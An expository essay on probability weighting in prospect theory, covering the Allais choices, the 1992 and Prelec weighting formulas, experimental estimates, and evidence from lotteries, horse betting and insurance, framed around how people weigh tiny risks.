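# Probability weighting in prospect theory and Pascalian intuitions about tiny risks

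## How prospect theory turns probabilities into decision weights

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. They built it to fit the choices people actually make, including choices that many theorists would call mistakes. People who know that an outcome has a 1% chance typically give it several times the influence it would have if they weighted it by its probability. An outcome's decision weight measures this influence, and the weighting function, w(p), converts stated probabilities into decision weights.

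Philosophers also ask how much a tiny chance of an enormous outcome should influence a decision. Their best-known puzzle is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff dominates the expected-value calculation. Prospect theory instead describes how people actually weigh small probabilities, without implying that those weights are reasonable.

### Certainty and the Allais choices

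Expected utility theory, which is older than prospect theory, evaluates a prospect, meaning a gamble described as a list of outcomes and their probabilities. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it. The prospect's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to money. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, the utility curve is concave and the person is averse to risk. The theory uses probabilities unaltered, however, so raising an outcome's probability from 10% to 11% adds as much expected utility as raising it from 99% to 100%.

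The French economist Maurice Allais challenged this feature in 1953 with a pair of hypothetical choices. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave respondents a version with smaller sums, in Israeli pounds. In Problem 1, respondents chose between a sure 2,400 and a prospect with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The sure 2,400 was chosen by 82%. Problem 2 removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the 33% chance of 2,500.

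With the utility of nothing set at zero, the two majority choices come to this:

- Problem 1: u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)
- Problem 2: 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400)

The lines contradict each other whatever the shape of the utility curve u, because the same two utilities appear in both. The pattern also occurs among people used to dealing with money. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, and 53% of them made both of the incompatible choices.

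Kahneman and Tversky attribute these choices to the certainty effect, people's tendency to give a sure outcome extra weight over one that is merely very likely. A difference of one percentage point matters to people in Problem 1, where it separates a guarantee from a near-guarantee, but hardly anyone cares about it in Problem 2, where it separates 33% from 34%.

When the outcome is a harm, certainty means freedom from the risk, and the same effect appears as zero-risk bias, in which people will pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with a hypothetical insurance policy. The customer pays half the usual premium. If damage occurs, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and the insurer covers everything, and an even chance that the insurer refunds the payment and covers nothing. Respondents were asked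 to imagine that they were nearly indifferent between buying full insurance and going without it, and 80% refused the half-price policy. A risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would accept it, because with a concave utility curve, paying half the premium reduces utility by no more than half as much as paying the whole premium, and it provides half the protection.

*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) reports surveys in which people wanted more than 20% off the premium to compensate for a 1% risk that the insurer would not pay. Under plausible utility functions, expected utility theory implies a discount of about 1%. *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020) used real payoffs with 181 participants and also found that willingness to pay fell sharply as the default risk rose.

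Kahneman and Tversky's other illustration, which they credit to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, involves someone forced to play Russian roulette who can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both purchases lower the chance of death by one sixth. If anything, the player facing four bullets should pay more, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die.

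### Chances near zero

The possibility effect is the extra weight an outcome gains when it goes from impossible to barely possible. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) pair this with the certainty effect: an event has more impact when it turns impossibility into possibility, or possibility into certainty, than when it makes a possibility somewhat more likely.

Three of the 1979 problems show the effect. In Problem 8, 73% of respondents preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of winning 3,000. When the same prizes had chances of 45% and 90%, also a two-to-one ratio, 86% chose the smaller prize. In Problem 14, 72% preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to receiving 5 for sure. Problem 14′ turned the gains into losses, and 83% preferred losing 5 for sure to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, which amounts to paying an insurance premium. In both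 versions, the gamble's expected value equaled the sure amount.

Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function, v, which measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position. It is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. A simple prospect that pays x with probability p is worth w(p) times v(x). Because v is concave for gains, winning 5,000 is worth less than a thousand times as much as winning 5, so a respondent who prefers the ticket in Problem 14 must be giving the 0.1% chance a weight above 0.001. The insurance choice also requires a weight above 0.001, because v is convex for losses and would otherwise favour taking the risk. Overweighting small probabilities can therefore explain why the same person buys both a lottery ticket and insurance, which the usual concave utility function cannot.

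This is overweighting of small probabilities, the first of the properties that Kahneman and Tversky ascribed to the weights in 1979. Another, subcertainty, means that the weights of an event and its complement add up to less than one. The Allais choices require this, since fitting both majority choices gives w(0.66) + w(0.34) < 1. The shortfall is the extra weight that people give to certainty. A third property, subproportionality, means that halving a probability reduces its weight by a much larger proportion when the probability is high than when it is low, as the choice between 45% and 90% and the choice between 0.1% and 0.2% illustrate.

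Overweighting a probability is different from overestimating it. A person who thinks plane crashes are more common than they are overestimates their probability, and accident statistics can correct the mistake. The respondents in Problem 14 were given the correct probability, and the theory assumes that they believed it. They still gave the event a weight greater than its probability, and statistics would have given them no new information. Outside the laboratory, where nobody supplies the probability, a person may both overestimate and overweight it, so a strong reaction to a remote danger is not enough to show which is happening.

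Kahneman and Tversky warned that people have trouble grasping extreme probabilities, so they either ignore a very unlikely event or overweight it. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the warning in 1992. It is therefore incomplete to say that, in prospect theory, people overweight rare events. The theory allows for ignoring them because people edit a prospect before evaluating it, rounding the numbers and sometimes dropping remote outcomes altogether. But it has no rule for when people will drop an outcome and when they will overweight it. Kahneman and Tversky also suspected a lower limit on how small a weight can be if the event gets any weight at all, which would mean that weights jump at zero instead of falling smoothly to it.

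### Why the weight must depend on rank

The 1979 theory had a technical flaw because it weighted each probability separately. Suppose a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055 and a 2% chance a weight of 0.081, and assume for simplicity that value equals money. A ticket with a 2% chance of $100 then scores 8.1. A slightly worse ticket pays $100 with probability 1% and $99 with another 1%. Each prize gets its own weight of 0.055, so this ticket scores about 10.9, even though it never pays more than the first and sometimes pays less. Economists call this a violation of dominance, and few of them will accept it in a theory of choice.

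A different curve would not have fixed the method. In *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, Wakker (1989) draws a prospect as a row of columns, with prizes as heights and weights as widths, so the total area is the prospect's value. As one prize falls towards the next, its column shrinks smoothly. When the two prizes become equal, their columns merge into one, whose width is the weight of the combined probability. Unless that width equals the sum of the two old widths, the total area jumps, and for some pairs of prizes the jump gives a worse prospect a higher value. Among increasing curves, only the straight line w(p) = p avoids such jumps everywhere, and it leaves probabilities unchanged. Kahneman and Tversky had dealt with the problem by assuming that people remove plainly dominated options while editing, which critics considered a patch.

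John Quiggin fixed this defect while trying to correct an earlier model that shared it. *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (Quiggin, 2022) recalls his central idea, that the weight of an outcome should depend on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. His example from 1982 is a worker whose income could be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and who also has one chance in 100,000 of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Any particular ordinary income, such as $20,439.72, has the same probability as the $1 million job, but it seems odd to suppose that the worker gives the two the same weight.

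Tversky and Kahneman took up the method in 1992 and called the result cumulative prospect theory. For gains it works as follows:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting that outcome or anything better, and apply w to it.
3. Subtract the figure for getting something strictly better. The difference is the outcome's decision weight.

The same steps apply to losses, starting from the worst outcome and using a separate weighting function. In the ticket example, the $100 prize still has a weight of 0.055, and the $99 prize gets 0.081 − 0.055 = 0.026. The worse ticket's value is now a little under 8.1, correctly below the better ticket's.

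The change also alters what overweighting means, because rare outcomes now gain weight when they are also extreme. Under the 1992 formula given below, a 1% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.055. A 1% chance of an outcome in the middle of the ranking, with 49% of the probability above it and 50% below, has a weight of about 0.005, half its probability.

### The 1992 formula and the price of a 1% chance

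Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape of the curve by diminishing sensitivity. A change matters less the further it lies from a natural boundary, and probability has two such boundaries, impossibility and certainty. Moving from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, therefore has more impact than moving from 30% to 40%. The result is a curve with an inverse-S shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flat in between. They wrote it with one parameter:

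w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g = 1, the decision weight equals the probability p, and lower values of g bend the curve more. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses from an experiment with 25 graduate students.

Suppose a prospect pays $200 with probability 1%, $50 with probability 9%, and otherwise nothing. The chance of getting at least $200 is 1%, so the $200 outcome has a weight of w(0.01) = 0.055. The chance of getting at least $50 is 10%, and w(0.10) is 0.186, so the $50 outcome has a weight of 0.186 − 0.055 = 0.131. Getting nothing has the remaining weight of 0.814, so the weights add up to one. If each probability were weighted separately, the 9% chance of $50 would have a weight of 0.177.

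Pricing a prospect takes the value function as well. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was v(x) = x^0.88. For a 1% chance of $200 and nothing else, the steps are:

- the value of the prize is 200^0.88, or about 105.9
- the value of the prospect is 0.055 × 105.9, or about 5.85
- the sure sum with that value is 5.85^(1/0.88), or about $7.50

The formula predicts that people will pay nearly four times the expected value of $2. Participants' median price was $10, so the prediction was about a quarter too low. This error is not very surprising, since Tversky and Kahneman vouched for their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

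The loss curve also explains why half-price insurance is unpopular. With g at 0.69, cutting a 1% risk to 0.5% lowers its decision weight from about 0.040 to 0.025, so the customer pays half the premium for only a 37% reduction in weight.

### Prelec's formula and its rivals

Tversky and Kahneman chose their formula because it was simple and fitted the data. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, instead derived one from conditions on preferences:

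w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1

As a approaches 1, the curve straightens into the diagonal, as in expected utility. Whatever the value of a, the curve crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, about 37%, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and 1 raised to any power is 1. The formula overweights probabilities below that point and underweights those above it. Other researchers, using other formulas, had estimated that the crossing was between 30% and 39%.

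The main condition behind Prelec's formula is compound invariance. His example is a person who is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Expected utility would require 1/4 in place of 1/6. Now suppose every win takes two successes in a row, so that each probability is squared. If this person finds $x for sure as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, compound invariance requires that a 1/4 chance of $x be exactly as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. The departure from expected utility thus keeps its form when chances compound. The formula meets this requirement because squaring a probability doubles its logarithm, which multiplies every (−ln p)^a by the same factor, 2^a, and leaves equal ratios of weights equal. The person in the example has an a of about 0.73.

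Testing this directly is awkward because it takes four judgments of indifference, each built on the one before, so errors accumulate. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, tested a simpler condition that leads to the same family of curves. Suppose someone values a chance q of playing a gamble with chance p of a prize as much as a single chance r of that prize. Under the condition, they should still value the two equally when all three probabilities are squared or cubed. In an experiment with 78 students and a €200 prize, the condition held both in the aggregate and for most individuals.

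Pascal's mugging concerns probabilities close to zero. There Prelec's weights approach zero very slowly, and proportional changes in probability come to have very little effect on them. With a = 0.65, the value he used for his plots, one chance in a million has a weight of 0.0040, about four thousand times its probability, and doubling the chance raises the weight by only a fifth. Prelec notes that, as a result, a larger but less likely prize is always preferred to a smaller one once both probabilities shrink far enough in the same proportion. He also shows that a different and equally tidy condition on preferences produces a curve that jumps at zero, much as Kahneman and Tversky had suspected in 1979, so the axioms alone do not settle how the weights behave there.

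A single parameter ties together two things that could vary separately: how well a person tells probabilities apart, and how attractive gambles are to that person overall. The two-parameter formulas pull them apart. Prelec's longer version is w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a), in which a governs sensitivity to changes in probability and a higher b lowers the whole curve, which for gains means more aversion to risk. Its main rival is the function that Pachur and Hertwig (2019), in *The weight of uncertain events*, trace to Goldstein and Einhorn:

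w(p) = d·p^c / (d·p^c + (1 − p)^c)

Here c sets the curvature and d sets the elevation. Tversky and Wakker report that a fit to the median choices of 40 people gave c = 0.69 and d = 0.77.

The table works out the weights under all three formulas. The prices in the last row keep the value exponent of 0.88 throughout.

| Stated probability | 1992 formula (g = 0.61) | 1998 formula (a = 0.65) | Two-parameter formula (c = 0.69, d = 0.77) |
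|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.00006 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.793 | 0.778 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.948 |
| Price of a 1% chance of $200 | $7.50 | $9.30 | $3.90 |

Between 10% and 90%, the columns are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with ordinary data. At 1%, the highest price is more than double the lowest. At one in a million, the largest weight is about seventy times the smallest, but these figures are extrapolated from choices at far higher probabilities. They also assume that the person gives the event some weight, whereas Kahneman and Tversky thought that many people would ignore it.

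## What experiments show about the weighing of rare events

Tversky and Kahneman based their 1992 curve on the choices of only 25 graduate students, recruited from Berkeley and Stanford, who had no special training in decision theory. Each was paid $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a prospect, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each amount. The computer then offered seven more amounts, closely spaced around the point where the student's preference had switched. These choices gave the prospect's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student found as good as the prospect.

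The students priced 56 prospects in this way, half of them gains and half losses. Their median answers for $100 show what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern:

| Prospect | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Averse |
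| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Seeking |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four parts of the pattern. The other three departed from it in the same way, mostly preferring to gamble on an unlikely loss rather than accept a small sure one.

The medians of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses come from curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to each student separately. Individual answers were noisy. When students priced the same prospect in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. The students' choices also did not affect their pay. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by citing an experiment by Colin Camerer with several hundred people, in which those who played their gambles for real answered much like those who did not.

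### Later estimates

Richard Gonzalez, who had helped run the 1992 experiment, published a more detailed study with George Wu in 1999. They had only ten participants, but each priced 165 gambles, enough to trace a curve for every person without assuming a formula. The curves differed considerably between people, particularly in elevation. When Gonzalez and Wu fitted the two-parameter formula to the median answers, they got a sensitivity (the c in that formula) of 0.44 and an elevation of 0.77. A sensitivity of 1 leaves the odds undistorted, and lower values flatten the middle of the curve.

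Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Average sensitivity was 0.68, with a 95% credible interval of 0.66 to 0.70, and average elevation was 0.98, which is close to neutral. They estimated a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1. The general shape of the curve is therefore among the best-supported findings in this field.

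The exact curve is much less certain. The middle half of the published sensitivity estimates runs from 0.55 to 0.83, and nearly 8% of all the estimates exceed 1, which would make the curve S-shaped instead of inverse-S-shaped. With elevation at 0.98, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.073 if sensitivity is 0.55 and 0.021 if it is 0.83. For a one-in-a-million chance, the weights at those two sensitivities differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

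The study features that Imai and colleagues recorded explained only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor was the method of measurement. Sensitivity was 0.17 lower in studies that asked for certainty equivalents from a list of sure amounts than in studies that offered simple choices between two gambles, and 0.11 lower in studies with hypothetical money than in studies with real money. These are comparisons between studies, so other differences could be responsible. Still, the 1992 experiment used sure amounts and did not tie payment to the answers, and both features are associated with a more strongly curved function.

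### Below one in a hundred

The 1992 data are sparse even at 1%. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at only $12. The median student also considered a 1% risk of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% risk of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. With the value exponent of 0.88, these four answers imply weights of 0.072, 0.046, 0.025 and 0.052 for the same stated probability. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had good reason not to claim that their formula was accurate this close to zero.

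At 1%, the 1992 formula and Prelec's both give weights inside that scatter. At one in a million, Prelec's weight is about eighteen times larger, and data from the usual range of probabilities cannot show which is more accurate. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott fitted 256 versions of the theory to people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles, and the best version used Prelec's one-parameter curve. But the ranking of the weighting formulas depended on which value function they were paired with, and a formula can fit choices at ordinary probabilities best while being badly wrong about remote ones.

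Imai and colleagues note that experiments rarely include extreme probabilities, for practical reasons. One obvious reason is money. A one-in-a-million chance of $200 is worth 1.4 cents under the 1992 formula and 38 cents under Prelec's, and few participants will think hard about either sum. With a $1 million prize, the same chance would be worth $69 and about $1,900, respectively. Those values would be easy to tell apart, but few research budgets could cover the prize.

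Those prices also depend on the value function, which nobody estimated for prizes of that size. Replacing the exponent of 0.88 with 0.67, which corresponds to Imai and colleagues' average for gains, cuts the $69 to about $3.40 with the same probability weight. Someone who pays little for a remote chance of a fortune may be giving the chance a small weight, or may not value the millionth dollar much.

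The limited direct evidence concerns the direction of the weighting more than its size. The 1979 choices at 0.1% imply weights above 0.001 for most respondents, though the stakes were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman cite a survey by Prelec in which most people preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Most also preferred a 1% chance of $30,000 plus a 32% chance of $20,000 to a 34% chance of $20,000. Together, these choices imply that going from 1% to 2% added at least as much weight as going from 33% to 34%, so the curve is steep near zero. They don't show its shape at one in a million, where a smooth average could also hide a split between people who ignore the chance and people who greatly overweight it.

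### When people learn the odds from experience

In all of these experiments, people read the probabilities from a page or a screen. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave the usual descriptions to only half of their 100 students. The other half saw two buttons, each of which drew an outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

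When the options were a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, 48% of the students who were told the probabilities took the gamble, against 20% of those who had sampled outcomes. The samplers behaved as if they gave the rare prize too little weight. This difference between choices from stated probabilities and choices from sampled outcomes is called the description-experience gap.

Much of it comes from small samples. The typical student drew about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. In seven draws, a 10% outcome fails to appear 48% of the time, and a 0.1% outcome fails to appear more than 99% of the time. A student who never saw the prize of 32 had no reason to think it existed. Such a student underestimated the prize's probability, so their choice doesn't show how they would have weighted a known 10% chance.

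In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled the sampling experiments, which included more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap was robust, but its size depended heavily on the kind of choice, especially on whether one option was safe. Small samples were its largest cause, though a smaller gap remained when there was almost no sampling error. In choices between a safe and a risky option, there were signs that people also weighted sampled probabilities differently from described ones.

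Imai and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which participants saw full descriptions of gambles and also drew samples from them, which told them nothing new. The usual insensitivity to probability disappeared, and participants chose broadly as standard economic theory predicts. If that result holds up, much of the inverse-S shape of the weighting function comes from the difficulty of using a bare percentage. Sampling can't help in the same way with a one-in-a-million event, however, because hardly anyone would draw one.

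### Where the shape might come from

Tversky and Kahneman explain the weighting curve's steep ends and flat middle by diminishing sensitivity, which they also apply to the value curve. But this leaves open why people respond to probabilities in this way.

One answer is that the brain represents probabilities imprecisely. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, set this out as a two-stage process. A probability produces a noisy internal signal, and the person's working estimate is the best guess given that signal and the probabilities they have come to expect. Three things then pull the estimate away from the true value:

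- Probabilities cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so errors near either end tend to push the estimate inwards.
- If the signal is more precise near the ends than in the middle, estimates move away from the ends.
- Estimates move towards the values that the person expects to meet.

Tong and colleagues tested the model on data from 86 people who estimated what share of the dots in a display were a given colour, and on data from lottery pricing and risky choice. In each case the best-fitting signal was most precise near 0 and 1, and the model predicted held-out answers better than fixed weighting functions did. They also ran an experiment in which the true shares clustered around two values. The expectations they inferred from people's answers followed the clusters, while the precision of the signal remained U-shaped.

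If people's expectations shift with what they have recently seen, a 1% chance may have different weights in different settings, which might explain some of the variation between studies. This account also makes overweighting harder to distinguish from overestimation, because a person may correctly repeat that the chance is 1% and still act on a larger internal estimate.

Models of this family disagree most about very small probabilities. If the boundary alone causes the distortion, the distortion should be largest at the ends of the scale, and the estimate of a tiny probability should stay well above zero. The standard weighting curve instead falls to zero as the probability does. Tong and colleagues count this mismatch against the boundary-only models, but judging dots is very different from judging a one-in-a-million chance.

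Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber's idea of cognitive uncertainty is closely related. In a 2023 study, they asked people how sure they were of their own valuations. Those who were less sure had flatter curves, as if they had started from a middling answer and adjusted it too little for the stated probability. In a 2009 brain imaging study, Ming Hsu and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, a region involved in valuing rewards, followed probability along a similarly bent curve. This result fits the general picture but does not show which explanation is correct.

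### Lotteries without risk

If the weighting curve comes from difficulty in processing numbers, it should appear even when payoffs are certain. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by pairing lotteries with "mirrors". The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is a certain payment of 10% of $25, or $2.50, described in the same format as the lottery. People valued lotteries and mirrors almost identically, overvaluing small percentages and undervaluing large ones, and those who made larger errors with mirrors also showed stronger distortions with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes as an attitude to risk is error caused by complexity.

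Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu soon challenged the finding, pointing out that 75% of the participants had made at least one error in the training questions. When they dropped those people and looked at median valuations, the effect in the mirrors seemed to disappear. Simonsohn also argued on Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, that people who value a mirror like a lottery may just have thought it was one.

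Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the median hid the effect. Among the remaining quarter of participants, average valuations still showed the pattern, because people who got a mirror wrong usually erred in the direction of prospect theory. Both sides can be right about the numbers, since the typical careful participant valued the mirrors correctly while a minority erred mostly in that direction. This is weaker than the original claim that people treat the two tasks alike, but it still leaves a bias that risk cannot explain.

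Even if the original result holds, the weighting curve would still describe people's choices, since they would still pay too much for a small chance, whatever the reason. The result matters more for whether anyone should respect the weights. A mistake in arithmetic is a weaker reason for a decision than a considered dislike of risk, and most people would want to correct the mistake if someone pointed it out.

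### Tests of the theory as a whole

Other critics accept that people distort probabilities but reject prospect theory. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each and paid them for one chosen at random, with net prizes of up to $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students. They then asked which of five theories best described each person. Rank-dependent utility, the model that grew out of Quiggin's work, came first, expected utility came second, and cumulative prospect theory best described hardly anyone.

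The main reason was the treatment of losses. Participants faced possible losses out of money the experimenters had just given them, and most seem to have considered only what they would have left at the end. Under prospect theory, they should have experienced a loss from a reference point. This counts against the reference point but not against decision weights, which rank-dependent utility also uses. The weights did not always have the expected shape, though. For the undergraduates as a group, the rank-dependent curve was concave, so it overweighted the better outcomes at every probability, not just at low ones.

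Harrison and Swarthout's finding against prospect theory also depends on how they scored it. They assigned a person to the theory only if it beat the alternatives by a statistically significant margin, which is hard to do with 100 choices per person. When they pooled the undergraduates' choices, the same kind of test favoured cumulative prospect theory, which predicted 76% of the choices correctly, against 73% for rank-dependent utility and 71% for expected utility. Cumulative prospect theory also did better when participants had earned the money they stood to lose.

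*Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* tests the other half of the 1992 revision, the rule that an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Under standard estimates for the same participants, changing an outcome's rank should have altered the relative weights by 20% to 40%, but the measured changes lay between −3% and +3%. The results also count against the older rule, which weights each probability separately, because participants did not make the dominated choices it predicts. To explain the results, the paper proposes an aversion to complexity, which generalises the certainty effect.

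The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006, uses no weights at all. It assumes that people compare gambles one feature at a time. For gains, they first compare the worst outcomes, and choose on that basis if these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. If not, they compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and choose on that basis if these differ by at least ten percentage points. Otherwise they take the gamble with the larger top prize.

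In the 1979 choice between a sure 5 and a 0.1% chance of 5,000, a person following the rule first compares the worst outcomes, 5 and 0, which differ by far less than the threshold of 500. The person then compares the probabilities of those outcomes, 100% and 99.9%, which are also too close to decide the choice. That leaves the best outcomes, 5 and 5,000, so the person takes the gamble. In the version for losses, the last step is to compare the worst losses, so the person accepts the sure loss of 5. The heuristic thus reproduces both the lottery choice and the insurance choice without assigning any weight to the 0.1%, whereas prospect theory explains them by overweighting.

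The priority heuristic would give the same two answers if the chance were one in a billion, since any probability that small falls under the ten-point threshold. This insensitivity is also a weakness. Brandstätter and colleagues found that the heuristic predicts choices well only when the two gambles have similar expected values, and a one-in-a-billion chance of winning 5,000 has a far lower expected value than a sure 5.

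## Lotteries, insurance and estimates of AI catastrophe

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see a probability written down. Someone who pays a lot to avoid a rare loss may be overweighting its probability or overestimating it. People who pay nothing may have dismissed the risk as too small to matter, or may never have thought about it.

### Lottery tickets and longshots

Suppose a $2 lottery ticket gives one chance in 300 million of winning $100 million, so its expected value is 33 cents. The 1992 formula gives that chance a decision weight about two thousand times its probability. The ticket is then worth $133 if the value exponent is 0.88, and $1.90, close to its price, if the exponent is 0.67. Prelec's curve and the 0.88 exponent value it at about $39,000. Prospect theory can therefore explain why people buy tickets, but at these odds its formulas could explain almost any price, so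 ticket sales are a poor test of them.

Lottery ticket purchases also have simpler explanations. A buyer who gets $1.67 worth of pleasure from imagining a win is not making a mistake and need not be overweighting the chance of winning. Other buyers may believe in lucky numbers, or have no clear idea of how small one in 300 million is. Economists have also proposed that some people's utility curves bend upwards over large gains, which would make them more willing to bet at long odds.

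Racetracks offer better evidence, because race records show how often horses at given odds win. Bettors put too much money on outsiders and too little on favourites, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), Snowberg and Wolfers measured it using 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001. Betting on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, while betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. At exactly 100/1, a 61% loss means the horse wins about one race in 260.

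These figures fit two explanations equally well. Bettors may judge the odds correctly and enjoy risk, or they may be indifferent to risk and treat small probabilities as larger than they are. To separate the two, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must name the first two horses in order. Let E be the odds on an exacta, p(A) the probability that horse A wins, and p(B|A) the probability that B comes second if A wins. The explanations imply different prices:

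- Taste for risk: p(A) × p(B|A) × U(E) = 1, where U(E) is the utility of winning at those odds and not betting has a utility of 1
- Distorted probabilities: w(p(A)) × w(p(B|A)) × (E + 1) = 1

If one horse is at 4/1 and another at 9/1, the second explanation implies that bettors give them weights of 1/5 and 1/10 to win. If the 4/1 horse wins, the other's weight for second place is 1/10 divided by the remaining 4/5, or 1/8. The exacta's weight is therefore 1/5 × 1/8, or 1/40, which implies odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 44/1. The average odds in the data matched both figures. A taste for risk would have produced lower payouts, since an exacta is a longer shot than either win bet and risk-lovers accept worse terms on longshots.

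Distorted probabilities predicted the price more closely than a taste for risk did for 58% of nearly 198,000 exactas. The figure was 71% for trifectas, which require the first three horses in order, but only 54% for quinellas, which require the first two in either order. This is good evidence against a taste for risk as the explanation, and against the idea that bettors are paying for the thrill or bragging rights of a big win, which would affect prices in the same way.

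The test depends on bettors judging a combined bet one step at a time. If they judged the probability of the whole combination directly, both explanations would predict the same prices. Snowberg and Wolfers call the distortions misperceptions but note that the curve could equally describe a preference, so their data can't separate overweighting from overestimation. The distortion is also milder than in most experiments. A Prelec curve with a = 0.93 fits the win bets and gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.016, compared with 0.067 at the value Prelec used for his plots.

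Prediction markets show the same bias. In a 2025 study, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange where a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought expensive contracts made a small profit. Anyone who reads a 5-cent price as a 5% probability is therefore likely to overestimate the event's probability, regardless of why buyers paid that much.

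### Overinsured cars and uninsured floods

Insurance customers usually choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied these choices in 4,170 US households that had car and home insurance from the same company. For car damage from causes other than collisions, such as theft, the average household had a 2.1% chance of making a claim in a year. Raising the deductible from $500 to $1,000 would have lowered its premium by about $23 a year and raised its expected payments on claims by about $10.50, yet fewer than 4% of households chose the $1,000 deductible.

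Ordinary risk aversion could explain some of this caution. Barseghyan and colleagues could estimate how much because the company offered several deductibles. Suppose a household would pay a certain amount to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If the household only overweights the chance of a claim, it would pay half as much for a further cut to $250. If its utility curve is concave, it would pay less than half, because each extra dollar of loss hurts more than the one before.

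According to the estimates, households weighted a 2% chance of a claim like an 8% chance, a 5% chance like 11%, and a 10% chance like 16%. At a 2% claim risk, $500 of extra cover pays out $10 on average, but the model household would pay $57 for it. It would pay $14 with risk aversion alone and $42 with the distorted probability alone. As the risk shrinks, the estimated curve approaches a value well above zero, which looks more like the jump that Kahneman and Tversky suspected in 1979 than like the later formulas. However, few households had a claim risk below 1%, so the data provide little evidence about the curve in that range.

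They also can't show whether households overweighted the risk or overestimated it. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that teaching people about their risks makes more sense if the problem is a mistaken belief.

People do not treat every rare loss this way, and insurers have trouble selling cover for floods and earthquakes. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) note in *Ignoring Disaster* that people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even on very favourable terms. The home policies in the deductible study excluded floods and earthquakes, so a household could overpay for a low deductible and still have no protection against losing the house to a flood.

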